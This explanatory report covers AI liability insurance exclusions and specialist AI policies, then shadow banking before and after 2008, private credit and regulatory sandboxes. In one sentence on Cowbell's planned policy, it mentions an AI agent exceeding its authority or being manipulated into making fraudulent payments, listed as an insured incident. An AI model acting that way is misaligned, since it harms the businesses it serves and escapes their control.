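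PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* cites an April 2026 report by the news site The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests, with the most approvals in Florida, Connecticut and Maryland. Insuraviews found that just over 41% of filings had been approved and less than 1% rejected. Both approval rates can be right, because more than half of the filings in the Insuraviews data had been neither approved nor rejected, and many were probably still pending. Regulators objected to overly broad wording, missing definitions of generative AI, the removal of the insurer's duty to defend its client, or conflicts with new state AI laws.

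Neither rate measures how many customers have lost cover. An insurer can file a form and never use it, or use it only for its riskiest clients. AIG said it had no plans to apply its exclusion. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. The co-founder of Testudo, a start-up that sells AI cover, had predicted that 95% would adopt them immediately. That forecast looks wrong, since *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in September that most insurers were still silent on AI.

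The filing data also provide little information about surplus lines insurers, which generally don't need state approval for their policy wording. According to Big “I”, some were excluding AI before the ISO forms came out. A business that loses AI cover from an admitted insurer could therefore find the same exclusion in the surplus lines market.

### Where an excluded risk can go

A business whose general liability policy has an AI exclusion may still have cover under another policy. Cyber policies remain the most stable source of AI cover, according to the law firm Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, and a claim about a biased hiring tool would probably fall under employment practices insurance. In October 2025 the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, compared 14 AI risks with eight types of policy. Of the 112 combinations, it marked 13 as available, nine as limited and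 90 as excluded. Counting exclusions overstates the problem, because a business needs only one suitable policy for each risk, and some policies aren't meant to cover certain risks, such as bodily injury under a cyber policy.

Another option is a specialist AI policy. Lloyd's of London backs several of these, so their growth would probably add to the surplus lines market. The head of the insurer CFC's US business says AI and the limits of state regulation are pushing more risk into surplus lines (Sellers, 2026, in *AI should inform underwriting decisions, not make them*). CFC sells AI cover, and its US head gave no figures to support the claim.

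Large companies can insure themselves, for instance by funding a subsidiary, called a captive, to cover their losses. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly looked into self-insurance. By October 2025, OpenAI had reportedly secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, far less than the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to pay to settle a single copyright case.

A small business can't usually do any of this, and it will recover little from its AI supplier. OpenAI's standard terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A clinic that spends $6,000 a year on a chatbot could recover at most $6,000 under such a clause, even if a patient won $2 million from the clinic. The cap has exceptions for some intellectual property claims, but not for injuries. If the clinic has no insurance and can't pay, the patient bears the rest of the loss.

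### Three specialist policies

AIUC offers up to $50 million of cover per client. It requires clients to be certified against AIUC-1, its own safety and reliability standard for AI agents, and outside evaluators retest the system every quarter. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became a named policyholder in February 2026.

Armilla, backed by the insurers Chaucer and Axis Capital, offers up to $25 million in coverage. Its policy covers AI that underperforms or produces made-up information, as well as some regulatory violations. The policy requires ongoing assessments of the model's quality, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026).

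Testudo's policy, launched in January 2026 through Lloyd's, is for medium and large companies that use other firms' generative AI. It covers legal claims over wrong answers, copyright, defamation, data leaks, injury and property damage. Testudo promises not to carry out "invasive" audits and can quote a price within an hour. Its chief executive told Ross (2026) that the quote depends on high-level facts about the client's business, its model provider and how it uses the model. Testudo also scans US court records for new kinds of AI claims and advises clients on reducing their exposure.

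A company whose chatbot keeps failing internal tests would have reason to prefer Testudo's approach to AIUC's. Testudo limits the risk of attracting such companies by turning away whole categories of customer, including AI developers and vendors that customise a model to build a specific product. AXA XL's 2024 add-on to cyber policies does nearly the opposite, covering companies that develop or run their own generative models but not those that use services such as ChatGPT.

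From January 2027, Cowbell will sell a policy to US businesses that use AI agents. The policy applies when there is an "AI Incident", such as an agent exceeding its authority or someone manipulating it into making fraudulent payments, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026).

### Lawsuits and demand

US lawsuits involving generative AI rose 978% from 2021 to 2025, according to *Smart Systems, Blind Spots*, a report by Hill and Pocock from the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re. The total since 2020 passed 700. Patent claims made up 11.9% of the cases, copyright claims 11.2%, and "personal injury" claims 10.2%. "Personal injury" here means privacy violations and misuse of personal data. The count came from Testudo, which benefits if companies worry about being sued.

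A count of lawsuits doesn't give a loss rate, which would compare what insurers paid with the number of businesses they covered, or harm with the amount of AI in use. Some suits fail, and a patent claim against a model developer doesn't show whether a clinic's chatbot hurts patients. The total also depends on what counts as an AI lawsuit. Wolfe Research estimated about 800 consumer AI-related suits in 2025 alone, more than Gallagher Re's approximate total for six years.

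Lawsuits may have become rarer relative to use. Gallagher Re reports that they grew 59% in 2024 and 137% in 2025. If those rates describe the running total, as CSIS suggests for the 978% figure, new suits rose from about 110 in 2024 to about 405 in 2025, a 3.7-fold increase. If they describe annual filings, the increase was 2.4-fold. Business spending on frontier AI grew faster than either, more than quadrupling in 2025, according to Trout and colleagues. This comparison can't show that AI is getting safer, because spending is a rough measure of use and suits often arrive years after the harm, but it does show why the 978% figure can't be read as a rise in danger.

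In a Geneva Association survey of 600 people who make insurance decisions for companies in six countries, more than 90% saw a need for AI cover, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. This interest may not lead to purchases. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells risk evidence to insurers, said in November 2026 that most companies hadn't bought an AI policy (Hinton, 2026, in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). Trout and colleagues forecast that cover worth billions of dollars per client is achievable by 2030 if insurers cooperate on data and standards.

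### Whether insurers can tell good AI from bad

CSIS argues that insurers are retreating mainly because they can't tell which models a client runs, what it uses them for or whether the controls it claims to have exist. A Lloyd's Market Association survey of 144 market participants in mid-2025 supports this. It found that insurers collected little data on AI use and that most answers were based on opinion.

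Suppose two clinics want cover for their chatbots. The careful clinic can expect claims of $10,000 a year and the careless one $50,000. An insurer that can't tell them apart might charge each $30,000. If the careful clinic finds that too expensive and declines, the insurer collects $30,000 against expected claims of $50,000, a problem called adverse selection. Moral hazard arises after the sale, for example if a clinic stops paying a nurse to check the chatbot's answers because the insurer will now pay for mistakes. An insurer that can't inspect its clients can't price either problem, so it limits the cover or refuses to sell it.

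The CSIS report recommends licensing private AI verifiers. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed this idea, paid for the report. The report's diagnosis has support from outside Fathom, but the funding is a reason to be more cautious about its recommendation.

The case for specialist insurers is that they have their own money at stake. Trout and colleagues argue that an insurer that pays for failures will learn which controls work and screen out clients that don't use them. Insurers did something similar for electricity when they founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test equipment for fire hazards. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan report that professional liability underwriters have begun asking about staff training, acceptable-use policies and human review of AI output, and that better controls should earn better terms.

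Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded in 2025 that cyber insurers had competed on price and breadth of cover instead of demanding good security, and that their requirements were shallow and unevenly enforced. Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two insurance law scholars, are more optimistic about the availability of AI cover. They note that existing policies already pay some AI claims, and they expect a dedicated market to develop as it did for cyber. Both views could be right, since the AI insurance market could grow large without making its customers safer.

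AIUC's quarterly tests show that insurers can demand evidence from clients, but most probably won't. A questionnaire records only what the client chooses to say, and a company whose ordinary policy still covers AI without mentioning it has little reason to pay extra for an audit. Exclusions could change that by sending companies to insurers that inspect them, but they could also send them to insurers that ask very little, or leave them uninsured. Inspecting clients one at a time also does little about flaws they share. Three model providers account for over 80% of deployments, so one defect could produce claims from thousands of well-run businesses at once.

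### The missing figure for surplus lines

Nobody appears to publish how much AI risk is in the surplus lines market. The stamping offices' premium totals have no separate category for AI. Trout and colleagues recommend that the NAIC and the Council of Lloyd's get insurers to report the number, premiums and loss ratios of their AI policies. CSIS says no institution has a national map of what businesses can and cannot insure; each state sees only its own filings.

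So it isn't possible to say whether the riskiest AI deployments are gathering in surplus lines, or whether the exclusions have moved any there. The estimate that over 90% of exposure was in silent cover suggests that specialist policies held little of it in early 2026. The rest was not necessarily with admitted insurers, because surplus lines policies can also provide silent cover. If AI risk were spread in proportion to general liability premium, surplus lines insurers would hold 39% of it before any client moved. A future report that they held 40% of AI liability would therefore be weak evidence of concentration.

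Lloyd's dealt with silent cyber cover by directing its syndicates in July 2019 to state whether each policy covered or excluded cyber losses. It phased in the rule from January 2020. CSIS wants US insurers to declare whether each line of business covers AI, excludes it or does not address it. Regulators could then see which insurers had kept the risk, but would still need details of the insured systems to know how serious it was.

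## Shadow banking before and after 2008

Lenders have repeatedly shifted business beyond the rules for banks, and economists have measured how much moved and why. Nobody can yet say how much AI risk has moved between insurance markets. The best-documented episodes in banking are the funding vehicles that banks ran before the 2008 financial crisis, the growth of nonbank mortgage lenders after it, and a 2013 crackdown on risky loans to companies.

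Capital requirements, which mostly don't apply to shadow banks, help explain why lenders do this. A bank's capital is roughly the money its shareholders have at stake, and it absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Before the crisis, US banks followed an international standard called Basel I, which required capital of at least 8% of a bank's assets after adjusting for their risk. Shareholders' money is an expensive way to fund loans, so a bank that can make the same loan with less capital earns more, as long as the loan is repaid.

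### Assets that left the balance sheet

A conduit was a separate company that a bank, its sponsor, set up to buy mortgages and other financial assets. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, collected data on every conduit that the rating agency Moody's covered between 2001 and 2009. A typical conduit bought assets that paid out over three to five years. It paid for them by selling asset-backed commercial paper, debt that usually fell due within 30 days, and repaid each batch by selling the next. The main buyers were money market funds, which want very safe investments. They accepted the paper because the sponsor almost always guaranteed it.

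| Guarantee | What the sponsor promised | Share of paper, January 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | To repay investors whatever happened to the assets | 13% |
| Liquidity | To repay investors unless the assets were already in default | 61% |
| Extendible notes | As for liquidity, but the conduit could delay repayment, usually by up to 60 days | 19% |
| Structured investment vehicle | As for liquidity, but the conduit also sold longer-term debt with no guarantee | 7% |

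Regulators treated a credit guarantee as equivalent to owning the assets, so they required full capital for it. They assumed that a liquidity guarantee protected investors only against a temporary shortage of buyers, and until 2004 US regulators required no capital for it.

Banks then wrote liquidity guarantees that covered nearly everything. The sponsoring bank owed nothing once the assets were in default, but the contract usually defined default as a credit rating below investment grade or missed payments above a set level. Rating agencies tended to give plenty of warning before such a downgrade, and missed payments build up slowly. The outstanding paper had a median maturity of 28 days, so an investor who heard bad news could wait for it to fall due, refuse to buy more and collect full repayment from the bank before the assets officially defaulted.

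A bank with $100 million of ordinary company loans on its own balance sheet needed $8 million of capital for them. In July 2004, US regulators settled on a permanent rule that counted only 10% of the amount under a liquidity guarantee, so the bank needed just $800,000 if the same loans sat in a conduit it guaranteed. If the loans later lost 5% of their value, the bank would bear a $5 million loss either way, but the capital required for the conduit would cover only 16% of it.

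US banks also had to pass a leverage test, which compares capital with total assets regardless of risk. New accounting rules threatened to bring the conduits' assets back into that total. Banks avoided this by selling "expected loss notes", whose buyers agreed to bear the average loss expected from past default rates. Because those rates were very low, the notes came to about 0.1% of a conduit's assets. A sponsor could sell $100,000 of notes, remove $100 million from the test and remain liable for any loss beyond the first $100,000. Citibank restructured two conduits with $93 billion of paper and kept less than $1 billion of their assets on its balance sheet.

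By January 2007 Citigroup was sponsoring $92.7 billion of conduit paper, slightly more than its $90.9 billion of core regulatory capital. The Dutch bank ABN Amro was sponsoring $68.6 billion with capital of $31.2 billion.

### Whether the capital rule caused the growth

The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding debt in vehicles much like conduits, and the US accounting standards body began to review such vehicles. Conduit paper stopped growing from late 2001 until late 2004. After the regulators made the exemption permanent, commercial banks' paper with liquidity guarantees rose from $500 billion in September 2004 to $900 billion in July 2007. Mortgage companies and specialist finance firms, which had less to gain from a bank capital exemption, showed no such increase.

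The timing fits, but those were also boom years for housing. Acharya and colleagues therefore looked for places and contracts where using a conduit didn't reduce the capital a bank had to hold. Spain and Portugal required the same capital for assets in a conduit as for assets on the balance sheet, and their banks sponsored no conduits. These are only two countries, and they may have differed from the rest of Europe in other ways.

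The comparison of contracts is more convincing. Among 126 large American and European banks, those with less capital relative to their total assets issued more paper with liquidity guarantees. A bank whose capital ratio was one standard deviation higher had about 40% less of this paper than average, relative to its equity. Credit guarantees, which gave investors almost the same protection but did not reduce the bank's capital requirement, showed no such pattern.

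A more innocent explanation for the guarantees is that banks often knew more than outside investors about the assets they put in conduits, and standing behind those assets gave them a reason to choose carefully. But a credit guarantee would have given them the same reason, so this doesn't explain why banks so strongly preferred guarantees that saved capital.

This was regulatory arbitrage on a very large scale. It was dangerous because conduits funded their assets with debt that came due every few weeks, which investors could refuse to renew, and because many banks used this arrangement at once. A regulator looking for risky assets would probably have missed the danger. Conduits mostly held assets with the top credit rating, AAA, or unrated assets of similar quality, so the exempt assets looked safer by rating than much of what banks kept on their books.

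Regulators had written the exemption themselves and could see the size of the conduit market, because Moody's published quarterly data on conduits and the Federal Reserve published weekly totals of their commercial paper. But the regulators' capital rules treated the guarantees as nearly risk-free.

### Who bore the losses

On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas stopped investors withdrawing money from three funds that held mortgage-backed securities, saying it could no longer value some of the assets fairly. Within a day, the interest rate that conduits paid on overnight commercial paper rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points above the federal funds rate. Investors stopped renewing the paper, much as depositors withdraw their money from a failing bank, and the amount outstanding fell from $1.3 trillion in July to $833 billion in December.

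Most investors got all their money back. Only 2.5% of the paper outstanding in July 2007 had defaulted by the end of 2008, and everyone with a liquidity guarantee was repaid in full. Some investors with the weaker guarantees suffered small losses, and conduits with those guarantees had more trouble selling new paper.

The sponsors bore nearly all of the rest. Acharya and colleagues estimated the banks' losses at $68 billion to $204 billion by assuming that the assets lost 5% to 15% of their value. The range indicates the scale of the damage and isn't a count of actual losses. Stock returns also suggest that the sponsors bore the losses. Over the three days around the BNP Paribas announcement, a bank whose conduit paper equalled its equity returned 1.1 percentage points less to shareholders than a bank with no conduits. Over a month, the gap was 2.3 points.

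Regulators and accountants later closed much of this route. From 2011, US banks had to count many securitised assets as their own when calculating capital, which brought more than $600 billion back onto their balance sheets. Over 80% of it was revolving consumer debt, such as credit card balances. *Regulating Banks in the Era of Fintech Shadow Banks* (Seru, 2019) describes a study by Tang of what happened next at LendingClub, a website that matched borrowers with individual investors. In counties where the change affected more banks, the number of loan applications to such sites rose by 25% and their dollar value by 39%. This shift was small, amounting to only 0.07 more applications per thousand inhabitants.

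### American mortgages from 2007 to 2015

The nonbank mortgage lenders that grew after the crisis were mostly independent companies, and many of their borrowers would once have gone to a bank. Shadow banks' share of new US home loans nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015. Possible causes include tighter bank rules and better technology, which let online lenders such as Quicken Loans make it much easier to apply.

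Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2018), in *Fintech, regulatory arbitrage, and the rise of shadow banks*, separated the two by studying four ways in which the burden on banks increased:

- Banks had to build up more capital after the crisis.
- A new international standard, Basel III, made it more expensive for them to own mortgage servicing rights, which are contracts to collect borrowers' payments for a fee.
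- They faced lawsuits over mortgages from before and during the crisis.
- The Office of Thrift Supervision, which had overseen savings banks, closed, and many of its lenders came under a different federal supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency.

These changes affected some counties more than others, depending on which banks lent there. Economists could therefore use a difference-in-differences test, the same kind of before-and-after comparison they made for the Clean Air Act. As an invented example, suppose the shadow banks' share rises from 30% to 50% in counties whose banks had to raise a lot of capital, and from 30% to 42% in counties whose banks did not. The 12-point rise in the second group is roughly what online applications and other factors would have caused anyway. The extra eight points in the first group are the estimated effect of the capital requirement.

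The method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same path. They might not have, because banks that needed capital may have been lending where the housing crash was worst. Having four separate tests helps, because a harsh local crash might explain why a county's banks were short of capital, but it less obviously explains what happened when a lender's supervisor changed.

In all four tests, banks cut lending in markets where they faced more constraints. Shadow banks replaced only part of that lending.

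County comparisons can't show how much of the national growth in shadow banking came from regulation, because banks everywhere faced some extra burden. To estimate this, Buchak and colleagues built a quantitative model of the mortgage market, in which regulation accounts for roughly 60% of the growth and technology for roughly 30%. This split depends on assumptions about how borrowers and lenders behave, so it is less certain than the finding that regulation mattered.

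Technology's part in the growth of shadow banking doesn't look like an attempt to avoid safeguards. Online lenders charged 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points more in interest, or about $350 to $400 a year on a $250,000 loan, and their customers seem to have paid this for convenience. Their borrowers were more creditworthy than those of other shadow banks, and more of their business was refinancing.

### Weaker borrowers and higher default rates

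Lending to less creditworthy borrowers shifted from banks to shadow banks. Seru, who also worked on the mortgage study, writes that tighter rules, heavier supervision and large fines made banks reluctant to lend to people with imperfect credit, and that shadow banks met the demand that remained. By the measures used for other exemptions, this is a change in the mix of cases. It suggests that riskier loans became more common outside the banks, which is consistent with risk concentrating there.

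A lender with more weak borrowers will have a higher default rate even if it is as careful as other lenders, so a higher rate at shadow banks would not show that they made those loans more likely to fail. A fair test would compare similar borrowers with similar loans at both kinds of lender.

It also matters who pays when a borrower defaults. Many Americans with weaker credit use mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration, a government agency, which bears most of the loss. Shadow banks and ordinary banks that make these loans may therefore have little of their own money at risk.

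In student lending, by contrast, some of the safest borrowers moved to a lightly regulated lender. The federal government charged borrowers a pooled interest rate that ignored their individual risk. SoFi, an online lender without a bank's obligations to serve a whole area, offered lower rates to graduates with good credit histories and promising incomes. Americans refinanced $25 billion of student loans between 2012 and 2018, mostly with online lenders, and SoFi led that market. The loss of these borrowers left the government's pool slightly riskier on average. Adverse selection can therefore harm the regulated part of a market if its prices are too uniform and an outsider can identify the low-risk customers.

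### The 2013 guidance on leveraged loans

Leveraged loans go to companies with credit ratings below investment grade, usually because they already owe a lot. Private equity firms often use them to buy companies. In 2013 the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators issued guidance warning that debt above six times a company's annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation would raise concerns in most industries. The guidance covered banks such as JPMorgan and Bank of America but not lenders without a bank.

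Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk*, found that the guidance mainly affected large, closely supervised banks, and that even those banks reacted only after regulators clarified their expectations in 2014. Leveraged lending then migrated to nonbanks. The timing suggests that the guidance caused this shift, since there is no particular reason a general change in investors' appetite for risk would have coincided with the clarification.

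The market as a whole kept growing. Seru reports that new leveraged loans in the United States increased by more than 40% between 2013 and 2017, to a record $1.03 trillion. Nonbanks supplied much of the growth, particularly in the most aggressive loans, and by 2017 four of them (Jefferies, Macquarie, KKR and Nomura) together had more than 10% of the market.

Kim and colleagues did not find that nonbanks had laxer lending policies than banks. This is compatible with Seru's account if the riskiest deals went to nonbanks, which judged them much as banks would have before the guidance. The study may also have missed a real difference. But the result counts against the simplest version of the worry, that the guidance moved lending from careful banks to reckless nonbanks.

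The more troubling finding was that nonbanks borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to fund their new leveraged lending. If so, banks had stopped making some of the loans directly and started lending to the firms that made them. The purpose of the borrowing is uncertain because money is hard to trace inside a company and a growing lender could have many reasons to borrow more.

A bank is safer lending to a nonbank than it was sponsoring a conduit. Suppose a nonbank holds $100 million of leveraged loans, funded with $40 million from its investors and $60 million borrowed from a bank. If the loans lose 20% of their value, the investors lose $20 million and the bank loses nothing. The bank loses money only if losses exceed $40 million. The sponsor of a conduit with the same assets and a liquidity guarantee would have lost nearly all of the $20 million.

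The protection is weaker if the nonbank has borrowed from several lenders against the same assets, or if many nonbanks draw on their credit lines in the same week. A regulator would need to know about both to judge the bank's risk, but neither appears in the total amount banks have lent.

By 2019 regulators had reversed several parts of the guidance, after a government watchdog objected that they had overreached.

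### The case for letting the lending move

Bank rules exist largely to protect depositors and the public insurance behind them. On that view, the rules are working when a risky loan moves from a bank to a pension fund or a private investment fund, because if the borrower fails, the loss falls on investors who accepted the risk and bank deposits are safe. The move would then be closer to an intended effect of the rules than to arbitrage, although the 2013 guidance did not call for nonbanks to make the loans.

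Borrowers can gain as well. A small business may want to borrow $100,000, which is often too little for a large bank to bother with and too much for a personal loan. Kabbage, an online lender, served such businesses by examining their sales, shipping costs and cash flow. If regulators had made it follow all the rules for banks, some of its customers might not have gotten a loan.

Much of the growth in nonbank lending happened before regulation tightened after the 2008 crisis. Seru cites research by Irani and others on syndicated loans, in which a group of lenders funds one borrower. Nonbanks' share of this funding rose from about 20% in 1992 to 70% in 2014. The same research found that nonbanks stepped in most for loans that required banks to hold more capital, and when banks were short of capital, so capital rules mattered throughout the period.

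Seru objects that regulators used to predict a rule's effect by looking only at banks. They expected higher capital requirements to reduce lending, but in some markets nonbank lenders took over the lending. The people who now bear the losses may be less able to afford them than the phrase "private investors" suggests, because pension funds and insurers also have obligations to ordinary people.

The argument is strongest for funds whose investors have committed their money for years and that have borrowed little from banks. It fails for conduits, which had short-term investors and a full bank guarantee. Much of the recent disagreement over private credit, the fastest-growing form of nonbank lending to companies, is about which of these it resembles.

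### Nonbank finance in 2026

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates national financial authorities, has measured nonbank finance every year since the crisis. Its latest figures, for the end of 2024, are in the *Global Monitoring Report on Nonbank Financial Intermediation 2025* (2025).

| | Assets, $ trillions | Share of global financial assets | Growth in 2024 |
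|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | 191.3 | 38.0% | 4.7% |
| All nonbank financial institutions | 256.8 | 51.0% | 9.4% |
| Nonbanks with bank-like risks (part of the row above) | 76.3 | 15.4% | 12.7% |

The $256.8 trillion figure is a poor measure of shadow banking because it includes pension funds, insurers and funds that own shares. Assets in share funds grew by 22.4% in 2024 without anyone avoiding a bank rule, and rising share prices accounted for more than 85% of the increase.

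The last row, which the FSB calls its narrow measure, comes closer. It covers lending and investment that could suffer a run, depend on short-term funding or have another weakness typical of banks. Investment funds that could suffer runs account for $58.1 trillion of it. Securitisation vehicles, which most resemble the old conduits, account for only $5.3 trillion and grew by 4.3%, slightly slower than banks. The narrow measure probably overstates the danger, because authorities classify each institution as if it had no safeguards.

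The Financial Stability Board's measure of shadow banking also leaves out most private credit. The board designed it to catch the weaknesses that caused the 2008 crisis, before private credit had grown much. Private credit funds usually borrow little, don't rely on short-term debt and don't let investors withdraw on demand, so most of them don't meet the measure's criteria. That supports the case for letting lending move to them, but it also means that the main international measure of shadow banking covers little of one of its fastest-growing parts.

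### Missing figures on private credit

In private credit, nonbank lenders negotiate a loan directly with a company, alone or in a small group. The FSB asked national authorities how much private credit they could find in their own records. They found about $0.5 trillion, while estimates from commercial data were $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. If the commercial estimates are right, official records captured between a quarter and a third of the market. The reporter Phoebe Seers notes that the Alternative Investment Management Association, an industry group, puts the total at $3.5 trillion.

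Part of the shortfall arose because some countries couldn't supply any figures. Eight jurisdictions, not including the United States, broke their estimates down by type of lender. Even where authorities had data on a nonbank's loans, they often couldn't tell whether it had made the loans or bought them from a bank. EU regulatory data had no separate category for private credit funds. American Banker's *Private credit opacity poses risk to financial system* adds that some of the useful information is behind paywalls.

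In May 2026 the FSB published its first report devoted to private credit. Available evidence indicates that private credit borrowers typically have lower credit quality and more debt than companies in comparable public markets (FSB, 2026). This is some evidence that risk has concentrated in private credit, although the comparison is with public markets, not bank loans.

Tighter bank regulation partly explains the sector's growth since the crisis, as Seers reports. But no one has produced an estimate for private credit like the 60% for mortgages, and companies may also choose private credit because they can get a tailored loan quickly from a single lender.

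Measuring harm is difficult because a company can be in serious trouble without formally defaulting. Some borrowers pay interest by adding it to the debt, an arrangement called payment in kind. A company that owes $100 million at 10% and pays this way for two years ends up owing $121 million, with no missed payment on record. Such arrangements have become more common. Insurance Journal's *FSB Watchdog Flags Risks in Banks' Growing Private Credit Ties* (2026) quotes John Schindler, the FSB's secretary general, as saying that default rates are moderate but rising, and that broader measures look more concerning. Those measures include distressed exchanges, in which lenders accept worse terms to avoid a formal default. Fund managers also have considerable discretion in valuing their loans, which they usually do once a quarter, so losses may take months to appear.

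Several recent failures have left creditors with losses and raised concerns about weak lending standards. First Brands, a US maker of car parts, and Tricolor, which sold used cars on credit, both collapsed in 2025. Both banks and private credit lenders had lent to them. In May 2026 HSBC reported an unexpected $400 million loss linked to the collapse of Market Financial Solutions, a British mortgage lender (The Standard, *Watchdog flags risks in banks growing private credit ties*). As with leveraged loans, a bank lost money on lending that took place largely outside the banking system.

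A few large losses don't show that private credit threatens the system. Known direct exposure is less than 0.5% of total bank assets, according to Insurance Journal. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, warned after the 2025 failures that more bad loans would emerge. Mallowstreet's *FSB warns of 'difficult to detect' risks in private credit* reports that he later told shareholders private credit probably wasn't a systemic risk.

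It is hard to know how far to trust the 0.5% figure. FSB members could identify about $220 billion in bank credit lines to private credit funds, including money the funds hadn't yet drawn. Some commercial estimates run from $270 billion to $500 billion. Even the highest estimate would be a small share of bank assets, so the direct loans alone are unlikely to cause a crisis.

Indirect exposure is harder to count. According to the FSB, banks also provide credit lines to companies that borrow from private credit funds. Suppose a bank lends $50 million to a fund and gives a $10 million credit line to one of the fund's borrowers. If that company gets into trouble, it may draw the whole $10 million just as the fund's assets lose value, but a table of bank lending to funds would show only the $50 million. Wealth Professional's *Private credit's retail boom is making regulators nervous* reports the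 FSB's concern that debt can also build up in layers, with companies, the private equity firms behind them, the funds and the funds' investors all potentially borrowing at once. Some banks struggle to add up such exposures or to test how they would fare in a downturn, according to Financial Planning's *Private credit opacity poses risk to financial system*.

Private credit is also losing some of the stability that made it look safer than conduits. More funds now let investors take money out at intervals, and managers increasingly sell them to wealthy individuals. After the failures of 2025, many investors asked for their money back, and several funds limited withdrawals. Such limits keep a fund from having to sell its loans cheaply, but other investors then learn that people are already waiting to withdraw.

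The FSB has proposed a common set of figures for authorities to collect, covering market size, borrowers' credit quality, leverage, investors' withdrawal rights, cross-border activity, concentration in particular sectors, and links with banks and insurers. It also wants better data on individual funds and loans, which would help supervisors spot a company that has borrowed from both a fund and a bank. The FSB can't compel anyone to supply this information, since its decisions don't bind its members.

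## Regulatory sandboxes in British finance, Utah legal services and European AI

A regulator that runs a sandbox knows every firm in it, whereas a financial supervisor may not know how many private credit funds have lent to the same company. The sandbox regulator chose the firms, agreed the terms of each trial and can stop a trial that goes wrong. A sandbox should therefore be the easiest residual lane to monitor, and careful selection could make it safer than the market outside. There is little good evidence on either point.

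### Britain's sandbox for financial firms

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in Britain, opened its sandbox in 2016. The government's chief scientific adviser had proposed the idea, modelling it on clinical trials of medicines.

A start-up that wanted to test an app for moving customers' savings between accounts, for example, had to persuade the FCA that the app belonged to a market the FCA regulates, was genuinely new and stood to benefit consumers. The firm also had to show that it needed a sandbox to test the app and was ready to begin.

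A financial firm normally needs full authorisation before it can offer a regulated service. In the sandbox it could get a restricted authorisation that covered only the test. The FCA could also waive or modify its own rules for the firm, explain how it would interpret them, or promise not to take enforcement action over the test. It could not set aside an Act of Parliament.

The FCA and the firm agreed case by case how many customers could take part, for how long, and how they would be protected. A small test limits the damage. If an app with 500 customers loses £40 for each of them, the total is £20,000, which the regulator can make the firm set aside in advance. When the test ended, the firm reported its results and either dropped the product or asked the FCA to lift the restriction, which required the firm to meet the ordinary rules.

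In 2017, the FCA reported that it had received 146 applications in the sandbox's first year. It accepted 50, and 41 of those firms ran a test. About 90% of the firms that finished testing in the first group were heading for a wider launch.

The FCA was also satisfied that the sandbox had protected consumers. It based this partly on having worked with firms to design safeguards for their tests, as the law professor Hilary Allen noted in *Regulatory Sandboxes* in 2025. That work doesn't show how many customers lost money.

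### What the sandbox did for its firms

Supporters of AI sandboxes often cite the British results. *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, reports that firms that completed testing received 6.6 times as much investment as their peers and that the sandbox cut the average time to authorisation by 40%. The first figure is nearly useless as a measure of the sandbox's effect. The FCA turned away two-thirds of applicants in the first year and looked for new products that were ready to launch, as investors do. Many of the firms it picked would probably have raised more money than their peers anyway.

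In a 2024 study, Giulio Cornelli and three co-authors tried to separate the two effects by comparing firms that entered the sandbox with similar firms that did not. Because the FCA admitted firms in batches, they could also use the timing of entry, which helps rule out a general boom in financial technology (fintech) as the explanation. Firms that entered raised about 15% more capital afterwards relative to those that stayed out, and were more likely to survive and to obtain patents. Selection probably explains much of the gap between 15% and 6.6 times, though the two funding figures measure somewhat different things.

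It is also unclear why investors responded. The sandbox may have made firms safer investments by settling how the rules applied to them, or investors may have treated admission as an endorsement by the FCA. Cornelli and colleagues found evidence consistent with the first explanation but didn't rule out the second. If the second is right, some of the money may have gone to firms the FCA had picked instead of equally good firms it had refused.

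### Allen's objection and the defenders' reply

Allen objects that all this evidence is about benefits to the firms. A firm that raises more money and survives longer benefits its owners, but its customers may be better or worse off, depending on what it sells. Funding and patents also don't show whether the FCA became any better at regulating the rest of the market. Cornelli and colleagues likewise caution that their results don't show that sandboxes benefit society overall.

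Allen argues that sandboxes, which are supposed to help regulators learn, give them an unrepresentative sample of firms. A firm that designed its product to comply with the law has no reason to apply, and neither does one that believes the law doesn't cover it. The regulator then works closely with the few firms it admits and wants them to succeed, so it may start to see the market as they do.

Sandboxes also take a lot of resources to run. A 2019 report by a United Nations adviser and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated how much they would need. It also concluded that regulators could settle most of the questions raised by sandbox tests without a live trial. If so, an advice desk might achieve much of what a sandbox does without waiving any rules.

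The most worrying evidence comes from Canada. Allen cites research by Douglas Sarro on provincial securities regulators, which had admitted cryptocurrency trading platforms to their sandboxes. When the trial periods ended, the platforms still couldn't comply with securities law. The regulators kept the exemptions rather than enforce the law, which would in effect have shut the businesses down. Sarro also found that the regulators tended to act on a risk only when it resembled one they knew from ordinary securities markets, or after it had caused enough harm to attract public attention.

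A temporary waiver had thus become a lasting exemption for firms that could not meet the main rules. Crypto may be an extreme case, since Allen thinks it profited mainly by avoiding those rules. Most British firms that tested under a restricted authorisation later got a full one, according to the FCA. Still, a regulator can avoid the Canadian problem only if it is willing to close a business that already has employees and customers, and it is better to decide that before the trial starts.

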